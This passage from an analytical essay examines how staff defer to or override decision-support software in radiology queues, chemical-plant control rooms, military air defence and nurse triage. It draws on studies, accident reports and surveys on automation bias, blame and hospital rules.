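Reordering the scan queue helps most where scans had waited longest. Radiologists already read emergency scans first, so software can do little to move them up the queue. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports a significant improvement for outpatients and inpatients but not for emergency cases. For strokes caused by a blocked large artery, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that software cut the time until doctors reached the artery by 23 minutes. The software did this partly by alerting the stroke team sooner, as well as by reordering the queue.

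In the first row of the table, the radiologists did not know that the software had reordered the scans, so they could not ignore or dispute the new order, and nobody had to persuade them to trust the software.

False flags also do less harm here than in sepsis. At a busy Australian trauma centre, 82% of the flags for brain bleeds were correct, according to *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*. The software looks for a bleed that is already on the image, whereas a sepsis model predicts an illness that may not have begun. A radiologist can also check a flag by looking at the scan, which they had to read anyway. In one study covered by *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection*, a false flag added a median of 1 minute 14 seconds to the reading time.

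### The wait for a bleed that the software missed

Moving one scan up the queue delays others, including any with bleeds the software missed. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, 176 of 3,902 emergency head scans, or 4.5%, showed a bleed. The tool in *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96%. As a rough estimate from these figures, the software would flag about 41 of the 45 bleeds in 1,000 scans, miss 4 and wrongly flag 38 scans without bleeds, so about 8% of all scans would move up the queue.

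Assume that scans arrive as fast as the radiologist can read them and that each takes equally long. A scan without a flag must then wait for everything that was ahead of it, plus the flagged scans that arrive in the meantime:

new wait = old wait / (1 − share of scans flagged)

The 4 missed bleeds each wait about 45 minutes longer (557 minutes instead of 512), while 41 others are each read about eight hours sooner. On waiting time alone, this is an excellent trade-off. The trade-off gets worse as a department adds software for more conditions. If the tools together flagged 30% of scans, the missed bleeds would wait 731 minutes, more than three and a half hours longer than the original 512.

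The calculation doesn't account for how doctors respond to the queue order. A ward doctor who knows about the software may take a scan's low place in the queue as a sign that it is clear, and not phone the radiologist about a patient who is getting drowsier. Doctors used to get scans moved up by making such calls, and without one, a patient whose scan the software missed could be delayed by far more than 45 minutes.

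### Whether radiologists look less carefully at unflagged scans

Eye-tracking experiments with mammograms give some reason to expect it, since radiologists looked less at images that an AI had wrongly cleared. Bleeds are also rare among the unflagged scans, which could add to the effect. In the example above, 1 in 22 of all scans showed a bleed, but fewer than 1 in 200 of the unflagged scans did. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that radiologists may miss more abnormalities when nearly everything they read is normal.

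The reading times suggest the opposite. In the study with the false flags, radiologists took a median of 1 minute 5 seconds longer over scans with a bleed that the software had missed, so they evidently did not skim them. But the study treated the radiologist's own report as the truth, so it could have counted a scan as normal when both the radiologist and the software had missed a bleed. The extra time was therefore measured only on bleeds that radiologists caught, and they may have spent it describing the bleed or puzzling over the missing flag.

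Careless reading would not necessarily raise the total number of missed bleeds. In the study of the tool with 92% sensitivity, general radiologists working without the Australian-style flags found 88% of bleeds, missing about 5 per 1,000 scans. A radiologist who accepted every correct flag and overlooked every other bleed would miss 4. Still, a radiologist and the software together can miss far fewer bleeds than either would alone. In the comparison of three algorithms, at least one algorithm flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, so their errors overlapped only in part. The software also looks only for bleeds, so it gives no help to a radiologist who hurries through a scan that shows a tumour or a fracture instead.

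A department could measure the effect by hiding the flags for a random half of its scans and having a second radiologist reread a sample of the unflagged ones. If the software reorders the list without telling the radiologist, any loss of care should be smaller because the radiologist has no flag to rely on.

### Errors that each design hides

Sepsis systems record ignored alerts, so underreliance is easy to count once the patient's diagnosis is known. Omission errors are harder to find. The Epic model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out those who developed sepsis in that time, who made up 30% of all sepsis patients at Michigan. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, the software would therefore flag 42, miss 28 and have no usable score for 30. Many of those 30 were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.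 The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so the misses would not include patients whose sepsis neither the software nor the staff recognised.

Edelson and colleagues warn that a tool that misses deteriorating patients can give staff a false sense of security. How far staff can rely on the absence of an alert depends on the system. A Michigan patient with no alert still had a 2.0% risk of sepsis, down from 4.1%, which doesn't justify skipping a check the nurse would otherwise have made. In the head-scan example, the absence of a flag lowers the risk of a bleed from 4.5% to 0.4%, so relying on it is much easier to justify.

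A reordered list has almost no underreliance, because following it takes no effort and departing from it does. For the same reason, it produces no overrides to review. During a rush, staff answer fewer alerts as the alerts pile up, so a warning system can lose its effect when it is most needed. A reordered queue, by contrast, helps flagged patients more as the backlog grows, but the patients it missed also wait longer.

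## Industrial alarm floods and accident reports

In an industrial control room, triage means deciding which alarm to deal with first. The operator watches the plant on screens, and an alarm sounds when a temperature, pressure or flow passes a set limit. If the operator finds and corrects the cause in time, the plant keeps running. Otherwise it may shut itself down, leak or explode.

A single fault in a plant can set off dozens of alarms as it spreads, whereas patients in a waiting room are mostly ill for separate reasons. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Nitrogen keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank. If the nitrogen stops while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, the pressure drops, air can enter and form a flammable mixture, and the tank may eventually collapse. Restoring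 the nitrogen solves all these problems, but an operator who answers the later alarms first may run out of time before reaching the cause.

Engineers usually give each alarm a priority in advance. The formaldehyde simulator in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) has 80 alarms, coloured yellow, orange or red for low, medium or high priority. Such a priority is a simple risk score that stays the same regardless of conditions in the plant.

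Even a simple score can be worth following when there are too many alarms to check. Suppose 40 alarms sound at once, each takes a minute to check, and the operator has ten minutes to find the only one that matters. Checking them in random order gives a 25% chance of finding it. If four alarms are red, and the important one is red 90% of the time, checking the red ones first raises the chance to about 92%. An experienced operator would do better than random order, but would have to beat 92% to justify ignoring the colours. But when the important alarm isn't red, an operator who checks the red ones first has only a 17% chance of finding it in time.

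### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and from *Alarm Systems*, Publication 191 of the British engineering association EEMUA, now in its fourth edition (2024). The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The table adds figures from the control-system makers ABB and Emerson and from the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*.

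| Measure | Benchmark | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average in steady operation | Under 1 alarm in 10 minutes | ABB, citing EEMUA 191 |
| Most an operator can manage over the long term | About 12 alarms an hour | Chemical Engineering |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 alarms | ABB, citing EEMUA 191 |
| End of a flood | Under 5 alarms in 10 minutes | IChemE |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1%, with action needed above 5% | Emerson |
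| Low, medium and high priority alarms | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Emerson |

An operator who gets twelve alarms an hour has five minutes for each, about as long as a triage nurse has for a patient. At the start of a flood, they have less than one minute per alarm. According to *Chemical Engineering*, operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

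These benchmarks are based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the standards, so they are closer to rules of thumb than to measured limits of human attention. They also count all alarms equally, although ten alarms from one familiar fault may be easier to handle than three from unrelated faults.

### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

In the experiment by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in the formaldehyde plant. All of them had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures for each fault. One group of 25 also had an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do.

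The AI looks for readings that conflict with the plant's settings, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic controller is on. It works out which fault would explain the conflict and predicts how the plant will behave over the next ten minutes. It then compares the possible actions by their expected value:

expected value of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

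This step gives a range for a setting, for example a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, suggests an exact figure such as 5.6. The screen shows this figure only if it lies inside the range. The operator has to make the change by hand.

In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow manually. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup. The third was an alarm flood in which a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. Nobody could repair the fault from the control room, so the operator had to call a supervisor and keep the temperature down while a colleague went to fix it.

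| Average time from the fault to the first corrective action | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control failure | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply failure | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. Part of the gain came from earlier warning, because the AI could report a fault before any alarm sounded. The times therefore don't show that people with the AI made better decisions once they knew about the fault.

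The shorter "response time" with the AI in the flood may also not have been a benefit. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same experiments, defines this measure in the flood scenario as how long the operator kept the reactor under control. If the earlier figures use the same definition, as seems likely, people with the AI lost control almost two minutes sooner, although this difference was not significant either.

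### Less awareness, but not clearly less work

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. When Mietkiewicz and colleagues questioned people during the scenarios, those with the AI scored significantly lower on situation awareness, but the groups did not differ when they rated their own awareness afterwards. People may not notice that they have stopped following the plant closely, in which case self-ratings would miss the loss.

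The AI did not measurably reduce overall workload on a standard questionnaire, but people who had it reported less frustration. Their heart rates were somewhat lower, though this result was borderline. Mietkiewicz and colleagues call this a reduction in workload, but less frustration with the same mental effort is a smaller benefit.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied the same two groups and give the total as 47 participants. They write in the abstract that awareness rose with the AI, but in their results it fell. Both groups did about equally well at recovering the plant and avoiding serious consequences, although reactions were faster with the AI.

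Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. But individuals varied: some followed only the AI, some used only the procedures, and some checked one against the other. Within the AI group, people whose settings were closer to the recommended ones had better situation awareness. As with the nurses who agreed with the triage tool, this may only mean that people who understood the plant chose similar settings anyway.

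### Why the experiment cannot measure overreliance

Overreliance can appear only when the advice is wrong, and none of the papers from this group reports deliberately including wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as an error. This method would give a perfect score to an operator who always deferred to the AI, and would count it as an error if an operator found a better setting.

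The AI's advice sometimes failed. In the nitrogen scenario, it first identified the valve control as the cause, then corrected its diagnosis about ten seconds later. In the alarm flood, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, and advised calling the supervisor only after that did not work. But trying the adjustment first was the correct procedure, so following that advice was not overreliance. A better test of overreliance would have had the AI persist with a wrong diagnosis while the plant's readings contradicted it.

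Observations in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, suggest that underreliance on the AI was common. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures. Others turned to the AI mainly when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. The decision rule for the hurried nurse would recommend the same if the AI is accurate. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

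Amazu and colleagues report that no participant followed the human supervisor's instruction during the alarm flood to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others. A flood may therefore weaken deference to good advice, because every new alarm draws the operator's attention away from it.

### What predicted success in the flood

*Managing the unexpected* covers the full experiment, in which 92 people worked in four groups with different kinds of support. Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 of them and used a Bayesian network and a logistic regression to estimate each group's chance of success.

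| Support | Nitrogen failure (network / regression) | Alarm flood (network / regression) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, no alarm priorities | 69% / 79% | 22% / 31% |
| Paper procedures, alarm priorities | 87% / 84% | 52% / 38% |
| On-screen procedures, alarm priorities | 86% / 87% | 36% / 43% |
| On-screen procedures, alarm priorities and AI | 91% / 89% | 31% / 45% |

The AI group did best in the nitrogen scenario under both models. In the flood, it ranked first under the regression but well behind the group with coloured alarms and a paper booklet under the network. The regression's ranking is largely due to how the researchers built it. They numbered the groups from 1 to 4 and used a single coefficient for that number. This assumes that every added tool changes the odds of success in the same direction, so the regression could hardly show the second group doing best.

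The network can show such a pattern, but the groups are small. If its percentages are close to the actual success rates, the 21-point gap between the booklet and the AI has a standard error of about 15 points and could easily be due to chance. The evidence for alarm priorities is a little stronger. People who had them failed significantly less often in the flood than people who did not (p = 0.034), but this was one of about 30 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

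Amazu and colleagues also looked for behaviour that predicted whether a person would succeed. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor in the network, followed by the scenario. The number of alarms the person acknowledged and the number of plant diagrams they opened improved the prediction a little. The time to the first action had no predictive value in either model. This matters for judging the AI because its clearest effect was to shorten that time.

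The network correctly predicted success or failure 89.5% of the time, but most of this accuracy comes from knowing the scenario. Judging by the network's own estimates, a rule that predicted failure for everyone in the flood and success for everyone else would be right about 82% of the time. The number of alarms is also partly a result of failure, since an operator who loses control of a plant sets off more alarms. A control room could use the alarm count as a warning only if the count from the first few minutes also predicted the outcome.

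When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires to the regression, people's ratings of their own awareness predicted success, but the answers they gave during the scenario did not. The AI had lowered scores on those answers without changing the self-ratings, so its effect on awareness may have done little harm here. However, people rated themselves after each scenario, and those who had just seen the reactor overheat had an obvious reason to score themselves low.

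Abbas and colleagues trained a model to predict from the plant's logs when an operator in the alarm flood was about to fail, with a reported accuracy of 95.8%. They propose that the software could then offer to take over, subject to the operator's approval. A weakness of this proposal is that the operator would have to decide whether to defer to the software just when it predicts they can no longer handle the plant.

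### Nuclear plants and maintenance

Research on nuclear control rooms has also focused on whether correct advice helps. Abbas and colleagues describe a study by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the correct procedure for an abnormal event. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Kang and Lee designed a system for the first stage of a nuclear emergency, and their tests showed it would reduce the operator's tasks by 95%. A reduction that large makes omission errors more dangerous, because an operator who performs only one task in twenty has fewer chances to notice when the system overlooks something.

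The students in these experiments are a poor guide to how licensed operators would respond to wrong advice. Those in the formaldehyde plant experiment had about an hour of training, whereas licensed operators have practised for years and know how the plant normally behaves, which should make a false diagnosis easier to spot. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts can become complacent too.

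In maintenance, software scores the risk that a machine will fail, and the planner usually has days to act on the score. Suppose 10 of a refinery's 1,000 pumps will fail within a month, and the software flags 8 of those and 50 others. Only 14% of the flags are correct, about the same as for the sepsis alerts at Michigan. But a technician can measure the vibration of all 58 flagged pumps in a few days and repair the ones that need it, so the planner has little reason to defer to the score or override it. The two pumps that the software missed are a bigger problem if the refinery stops its routine inspections.

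### Milford Haven, 1994

Accident reports describe how experienced operators acted in real danger. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from one of its units and exploded, injuring 26 people.

The immediate cause of the accident was a valve that had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, according to a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out. An overview of the process might have shown the operators that more liquid was entering than leaving, but their screens did not provide one.

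HSE's full investigation found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 25 times the rate that defines a flood. The system classed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the priorities gave little help. If the alarms sounded in those proportions, about 240 of the 275 were high priority. With the 5% that the benchmark recommends, there would have been about 14, or one every 47 seconds, which two people might have managed.

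The operators deferred to a machine in one respect when they accepted that the valve was open. But by the reasoning of Jovchevski and colleagues, this may not count as automation bias if the workload left them no real chance to find the contrary evidence. Before the alarm flood, the operators had several hours in which they could have stopped the unit. Their attempts to keep it running, which HSE lists among the failures, were partly responsible for the shortage of time at the end.

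### Two shootings and opposite errors

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operated Patriot, a missile system that tracks and classifies objects in the air. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, so the battery itself appeared to be the target. In April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

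The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew more information. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

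The crew's mistake can fairly be called a commission error under time pressure, but they had little evidence against the classification. The best evidence they could have used was that real missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false classifications alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. This is a rough illustration, since some aircraft never passed a battery and others passed several.

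The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed the airliner was a fighter diving towards them. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending.

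The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, while his ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigation suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to unknowingly distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

The passengers of Flight 655 might have survived if the operators had deferred more to the machine's data, whereas more scepticism might have saved the Tornado's crew. Neither case supports a general rule about how far people should trust machines under time pressure. In both cases, the operators had to decide within minutes, and someone expected a threat that was much rarer than ordinary air traffic.

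### What hindsight and selection do to these cases

Anyone who reads about Milford Haven already knows that the valve mattered, but the operators had to pick it out from hundreds of other signals without knowing that an explosion was coming. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias makes people look careless if they followed a machine that was wrong, and reckless if they overrode one that was right.

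Accident reports are also a selected sample, because investigators rarely write about the occasions when an operator followed the software and nothing happened. Suppose operators follow the software's diagnosis in 8,000 of 10,000 alarm floods, and 1% of those end in an accident. They override it in the other 2,000, and 3% of those end in an accident. The reports would then describe 80 accidents in which operators followed the software and 60 in which they overrode it, even though the accident rate was three times as high when they overrode it.

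| Operator's decision | Floods | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Overrides the software | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The accident files would then contain more cases of deference than of overriding, even though the accident rate was three times as high when operators overrode the software as when they followed it. An investigator with only the 140 accident reports could not calculate either rate. Even knowing both rates would not prove that following the software was safer, because operators may override it mostly in the hardest floods.

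Accident reports are still good evidence of how things can go wrong. At Milford Haven, a false indication persisted for hours in a control room, and in the Vincennes case, trained people misread a correct display. But these reports provide little evidence of how often such errors happen. To find that out, a company would need to keep records of alarm floods that ended safely, including what the software advised and what the operators did.

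None of the three systems produced an AI risk score like those nurses now see. The refinery's screen showed a faulty valve signal, Patriot applied fixed rules to flight data, and Aegis displayed measurements. An AI score can also fail by being wrong for a whole group of cases that differ from its training data.

### How far a plant resembles a hospital

An emergency department sees critically ill patients every day, so a hospital can check its model against thousands of known outcomes. Major explosions are far too rare for a plant to do the same, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues built their model largely from physical equations and expert judgement. The equations should still hold in conditions that no plant has experienced, but nobody can test the model's estimate of an explosion's probability against a record of explosions. The base rate of real faults also changes suddenly in a plant. An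 alarm on a quiet day is often a nuisance, but during an alarm flood something has almost certainly gone wrong, and the operator has to find out where.

Operators usually get quicker feedback than nurses. If they change the nitrogen flow and the pressure doesn't recover, they know within minutes that the diagnosis or the adjustment was wrong. So operators who defer to a wrong recommendation have a better chance of correcting it, if the instruments work and the plant reacts before the limit is passed. At Milford Haven, the false valve signal removed much of this protection.

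Simulators also make deference easier to study in industry than in hospitals. A power company can put its own operators through the same simulated emergency many times and make the software wrong in some of the runs. This would measure deference under realistic time pressure without endangering anyone. Hospitals can simulate a single patient well, as the intensive-care study with the mannequin did, but a crowded waiting room is harder to reproduce.

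The greatest difference is that operators can often stop the process. Shutting down a unit can give them hours to find a fault, but it loses production and carries some risk of its own. How sure they need to be before stopping depends on how much a shutdown and an accident would each cost. In the model by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, a tank explosion costs around $1 million. If a needless shutdown cost $100,000, stopping would be worthwhile when the risk of an explosion exceeded about 9%. If an explosion cost $50 million, a risk of 0.2% would be enough. An operator who defers to such a system also accepts the accident cost built into it, which may not appear on the screen.

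A rule such as "if in doubt, stop" suits a chemical plant much better than an emergency department, because a nurse can't stop a patient's illness. The nearest equivalents are to attach a monitor, order a quick ECG or move the patient to a bed where staff can watch them, and each uses time or space that another patient may need. A Patriot crew had even less scope to apply the rule, since holding fire is safe only if the approaching object is not a missile.

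The controls that put a system into a safe state also need good design. Amazu and colleagues report that one participant in the formaldehyde experiments accidentally shut down the whole plant because the emergency button was the same blue as the button for closing a window.

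## Who answers for an override

Fear of blame can affect how much staff defer to a risk score, even when the score's accuracy and the time available stay the same. A nurse who overrides a score may have to explain why a patient died in the waiting room, just as an operator who shuts down a plant for a false alarm has to explain the lost production. Staff may also have to answer for following a score that was wrong, so fear of blame can either increase or reduce deference.

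### What triage nurses in Shanghai expect

*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports on interviews conducted in late 2025 with 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, ten of whom had used AI triage software. Those ten could change the software's triage level when they disagreed with it, but they knew of no clear rule about when they should. Nurses were also unsure who would be responsible if a patient was harmed. One asked who would answer for a delay if a nurse had followed the software's prompts exactly.

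The researchers suggest that junior nurses may follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to change its results for fear of a dispute. This interpretation is plausible, but none of the nurses they quote describes doing either. Head nurses also helped recruit the participants, which may have made some participants reluctant to criticise the software or their hospital.

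A larger survey from the same city measured how safe nurses feel when they question the software. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine hospitals piloting the same system. They analysed replies from 162 nurses, all of whom had used the system for at least three months. The system recommended a triage level, and the nurse made the final decision and was responsible for it.

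Psychological safety here means a nurse feels able to use, question or override the AI, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame. The survey measured this and five other attitudes with three questions each, on a seven-point scale. The coefficients below are in standard deviations. For example, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety viewed the AI 0.40 standard deviations more favourably, with the other two influences on attitude held constant.

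| Association | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with triage work → favourable attitude | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.57 |
| Psychological safety → favourable attitude | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Understandable reasons → favourable attitude | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Favourable attitude → intention to use the AI | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The model links psychological safety to intention only through attitude. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of about 0.25.

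Perceived risk, which covered clinical errors, unclear law and professional accountability, mattered less than the interviews suggest. It had almost no correlation with attitude or intention. Jiang and colleagues found that the link between a favourable attitude and the intention to use the AI was weaker among nurses who saw more risk (0.49, compared with 0.77 among those who saw less). But the evidence for this difference is borderline, because the p-value was 0.039 but the confidence interval included zero.

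None of this measures deference, because a nurse who intends to keep using the software may accept every suggestion or override half of them. A nurse who feels safe to question the AI might well accept more suggestions and also override more. Jiang and colleagues did not have the system's logs, so they could not compare nurses' intentions with their actions. They recommend that future studies include override rates. Nurses at a pilot hospital may also have little choice about using the system, which makes their stated intention hard to interpret.

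In the survey, nurses with more years in emergency care did not differ detectably from newer ones in perceived risk, psychological safety or intention, which is little evidence that experience determines who fears a dispute. Psychological safety did not vary measurably between the nine hospitals either. Some difference would be expected if it depended mainly on each hospital's policy on blame, unless all nine had similar policies. It therefore remains unclear whether a hospital could make its nurses feel safer by changing its rules.

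### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. A senior cardiologist expected to be questioned for not following the AI if it had been right and the patient did badly. If the AI had been wrong, the cardiologist expected to be responsible anyway, as the professional in charge. A psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation, and did not know whether the hospital or the software company would share the blame.

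A doctor who expects blame both for wrongly following a score and for wrongly overriding it has no reason to favour either, unless one kind of blame is more likely or more severe. Inexperience may make deference more likely. An emergency doctor in the second year of practice described AI as a reassuring "silent supervisor", while a surgeon worried that junior doctors would not feel able to question a confident answer. A senior nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because she couldn't evaluate an algorithm herself. She would then be deferring to the hospital's judgement as well as to the software. Many of the people Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed were imagining future tools, so their answers reflect expectations more than experience.

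Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the cardiologist's fear is realistic. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had no AI and 50% if the AI had missed the bleed too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. Rejecting a correct flag clearly increased support for the patient, but having an AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist no statistically significant protection.

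An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, published in 2021, gave 2,000 American adults stories about a doctor who harmed a patient after receiving AI advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting it brought no similar benefit. Both experiments used short written cases about doctors. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and they may judge a triage nurse with four minutes per patient more leniently. Still, a clinician who heard of these results would have a reason to follow the AI that is unrelated to its accuracy.

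### When hospital rules favour the software

Some nurses have less freedom than those in Shanghai. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which a Nevada hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis. Following the hospital's protocol, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, an experienced nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure.

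The flag may have been right, since dialysis patients get sepsis too. The danger came from the treatment the protocol called for in response. Hart had evidence the protocol did not take into account, but he had to defy a colleague to act on it. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

When an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure it had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Such a rule may prevent some dangerous dismissals, but finding a doctor takes time, so the busier the ward, the more the rule favours following the alert.

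A hospital can also control nurses' priorities without telling them to accept a score. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at another Californian hospital, estimated that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Nurses had to assess the patient after every alert, even if this took them away from someone already at high risk. They could disagree with the software's alert once they arrived, but it had already determined whom they saw first.

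These cases show that pressure to follow software exists, but not how common it is. Journalists may be more likely to report a case in which a doctor proved the nurse right than one in which the nurse refused to follow the software and was wrong. A nurses' union survey gives a rough idea of scale: 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of patient outcomes could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). But these nurses may still be free to act against a score, so 40% is not the share who must defer. The union also campaigns on the issue, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

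The AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry, published a longer account, *AI Comes for Nursing*, in November 2026. Wells and Park (2026) argue in it that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They drew on focus groups with nurses, but for this claim they cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article, so their report adds little independent evidence for it. Their opening story follows "Susan", a fictional composite of real nurses. She cannot find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software, so she has to work a shift she had asked to have off. The three tools Wells and Park examine in depth handle scheduling, patient monitoring and medical notes, not triage.

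The American Nurses Association holds that nurses must be the final authority in care decisions and that opaque systems are incompatible with professional accountability, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Hart and Beebe were accountable for care decisions but lacked the authority to make them. A nurse in that position can be blamed for the outcome of a decision that the hospital's rules had already determined.

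### One click to agree, a sentence to disagree

Software can discourage overrides even where nurses have full authority to make them. Suppose a nurse can accept a suggested level with one click but must type a reason to change it, and the change goes into a log that managers can search. If a patient later deteriorates, a reviewer will find a signed reason if the nurse overrode the suggestion, but no comparable record if the nurse accepted a bad one.

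The worked example of the hurried and unhurried nurse shows how small this burden has to be to change decisions. There, a needless upgrade counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed critical illness as 9, so the nurse should upgrade any patient whose risk is above 10%. Let c be the personal cost of an override, in the same units. A nurse who counts this cost will override only in these cases:

- upgrade an unflagged patient if the risk is above (1 + c) / 10
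- leave a flagged patient in place if the risk is below (1 − c) / 10

If c is 0.75, the two thresholds become 17.5% and 2.5%. The risk is 17.4% for patients whom only the unhurried nurse suspects and 4.2% for those whom only the software flags. The nurse should override the software in both cases but will now accept its answer, which doubles the harm per 1,000 patients from 92.5 units to 185. A burden on the nurse worth less than one needless upgrade can therefore cancel all the benefit of the nurse's better judgement.

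The same burden makes no difference to a hurried nurse, who should follow the flag anyway. It could help nurses who tend to be wrong when they disagree with the flag, like the low-agreement group in Taylor's study. Requiring a reason therefore does the most harm among skilled nurses who have time to think. Nurses also take longer to catch up on typing when there is a queue, so the burden, c, probably differs between noon and midnight.

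Fear of blame should also make nurses more willing to override a score by raising a patient's urgency than by lowering it. A wrong downgrade harms one identifiable patient, whose family can ask for the records, while a needless upgrade harms people further back in the queue, who will rarely learn why they waited. If the software suggests the lower level, however, the nurse may face less blame for a downgrade. A hospital could check whether this affects decisions by comparing how often nurses downgrade similar patients with and without that suggestion.

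Hospitals still have a good reason to record overrides, because without a record they can't find out whether the nurse or the software was right. The imbalance comes from asking nurses to explain their decision when they override a score but not when they follow it.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes, as an example, software that puts emergency-department patients in order of priority, even if it makes no clinical assessment. Software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, as the cardiac-arrest model in Copenhagen did, is also high-risk, but software that only transcribes the calls is not. The Act's list can also cover control-room software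 if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants, although product-safety rules may cover some of their software.

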